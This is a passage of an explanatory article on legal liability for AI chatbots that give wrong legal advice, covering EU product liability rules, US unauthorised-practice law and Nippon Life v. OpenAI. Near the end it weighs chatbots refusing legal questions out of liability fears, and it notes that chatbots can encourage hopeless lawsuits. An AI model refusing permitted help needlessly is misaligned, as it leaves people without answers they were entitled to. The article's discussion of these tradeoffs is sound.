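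These warnings are hard to reconcile with how companies describe their models. Escher and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its 2023 principles, told Claude to choose the response that least resembled specific legal advice. The 2026 version compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge who speaks frankly. A claimant could argue that such a description invites users to rely on the answers, while the company would point to its terms.

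In the UK and the European Union, an unfair contract term doesn't bind a consumer, so a court there might disregard a very low cap on liability. The user would still have to prove that the company owed a duty, that it broke that duty and that the right answer would have led to a better result. For a missed rent challenge, proving the last point means estimating what the tribunal would have decided.

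### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability, users wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but it doesn't cover most losses from wrong legal advice. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they took care.

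The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss. A tenant in Berlin who pays too much rent after a wrong answer therefore can't use it to recover the money. A tenant who became clinically depressed after losing a home might have a claim, but would have to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused the illness.

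Another obstacle is that, according to the directive's introductory notes, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the old rules in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself is now a product, so courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

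National laws on contract and negligence still apply to financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Rules against unauthorised legal practice

American states restrict who may give legal advice, partly to protect the public from incompetent advisers. Escher and colleagues explain that a person who breaks these rules can be fined, jailed or ordered to stop. These penalties don't necessarily compensate the client. A client can sue a lawyer for malpractice but generally can't sue a non-lawyer for it, because there was no lawyer-client relationship.

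In 1999, a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, amounted to the practice of law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a suitable disclaimer. A chatbot's provider might try to use this exemption, but other states may treat chatbots differently.

In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, the main current case, the insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a woman with a claim against the insurer and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is a tool and not a "person". Escher and colleagues counter that the rules usually depend on what an adviser does, not on whether the advice comes from a person, a book or a chatbot. OpenAI's motion was the latest step they reported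 in their November 2026 audit.

The insurer Nippon is suing OpenAI over Nippon's own costs, not the user's. A chatbot that encourages a hopeless claim can also impose a loss on the opponent, who has to read and answer every filing. A win for Nippon might make OpenAI more cautious, but it wouldn't compensate a tenant who had received bad advice.

Few states have updated their rules to address chatbots. A 2025 New York Senate bill, S7263, proposed letting users sue a chatbot's operator for damages if the chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional may give. Under the bill, operators could not avoid liability just by telling users they were talking to an AI.

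Licensing rules matter less in England and Wales, where the law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised lawyers. Anyone may explain tenancy or consumer law, so a chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong deadline doesn't break a licensing rule.

### Would stricter liability protect users?

Escher and colleagues want authorities to use the existing rules on legal practice and consumer protection law. They argue that companies have already moved into lawyers' work by choosing to make their models more helpful, while users have none of the protections that a lawyer's client gets, such as confidentiality and compensation. They think it isn't enough to assert that a chatbot is better than nothing.

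Other scholars would relax the rules because so many people can't afford a lawyer. They can point to research on human advisers, cited in the same audit, in which lawyers made more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers did. Most enforcement officials reported few cases of serious harm to consumers in a given year. The rules may therefore partly protect lawyers from competition. But clients who never learn that their advice was wrong don't complain, so the figures may understate the harm.

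Evidence from the courts is also hard to interpret. Since ChatGPT's release, the number of people bringing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that those who draft documents with AI do worse, but the drafting may not be the reason, since AI could also be encouraging people to bring weaker cases that a lawyer would have refused.

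Whether a chatbot's refusal to answer helps or harms someone depends largely on what other help they can get. As an invented example, suppose a tenant has a 30% chance of finding the right deadline alone, and a chatbot gives the right one 90% of the time. If the provider refuses to answer for fear of liability, the tenant is much more likely to miss the deadline. But if the tenant can easily reach an adviser who is right 98% of the time, a refusal that sends them there is an improvement.

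A wrong answer can be worse than no answer. A tenant who stops paying rent on a chatbot's advice could lose a home they would otherwise have kept, whereas a tenant who is told the wrong deadline may be no worse off than one who never hears of a deadline. If providers were liable only for harmful instructions, such as telling a tenant to stop paying rent, they would be freer to explain deadlines, but courts would have to decide which answers counted as harmful instructions.

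Some scholars propose exempting chatbots from the rules on practicing law only if they pass an independent test. This could work for narrow tools with a simple goal and procedure, such as those that help people clear a criminal record. It would be harder for a general chatbot, which would need testing on every area of law in every state.

The argument about access to justice is much weaker when a chatbot speaks for a landlord or a retailer. Making Colony keep its word about 30 November would give landlords a reason to check what their AI agents promise before they send the sheriff, without stopping anyone from asking a legal question.
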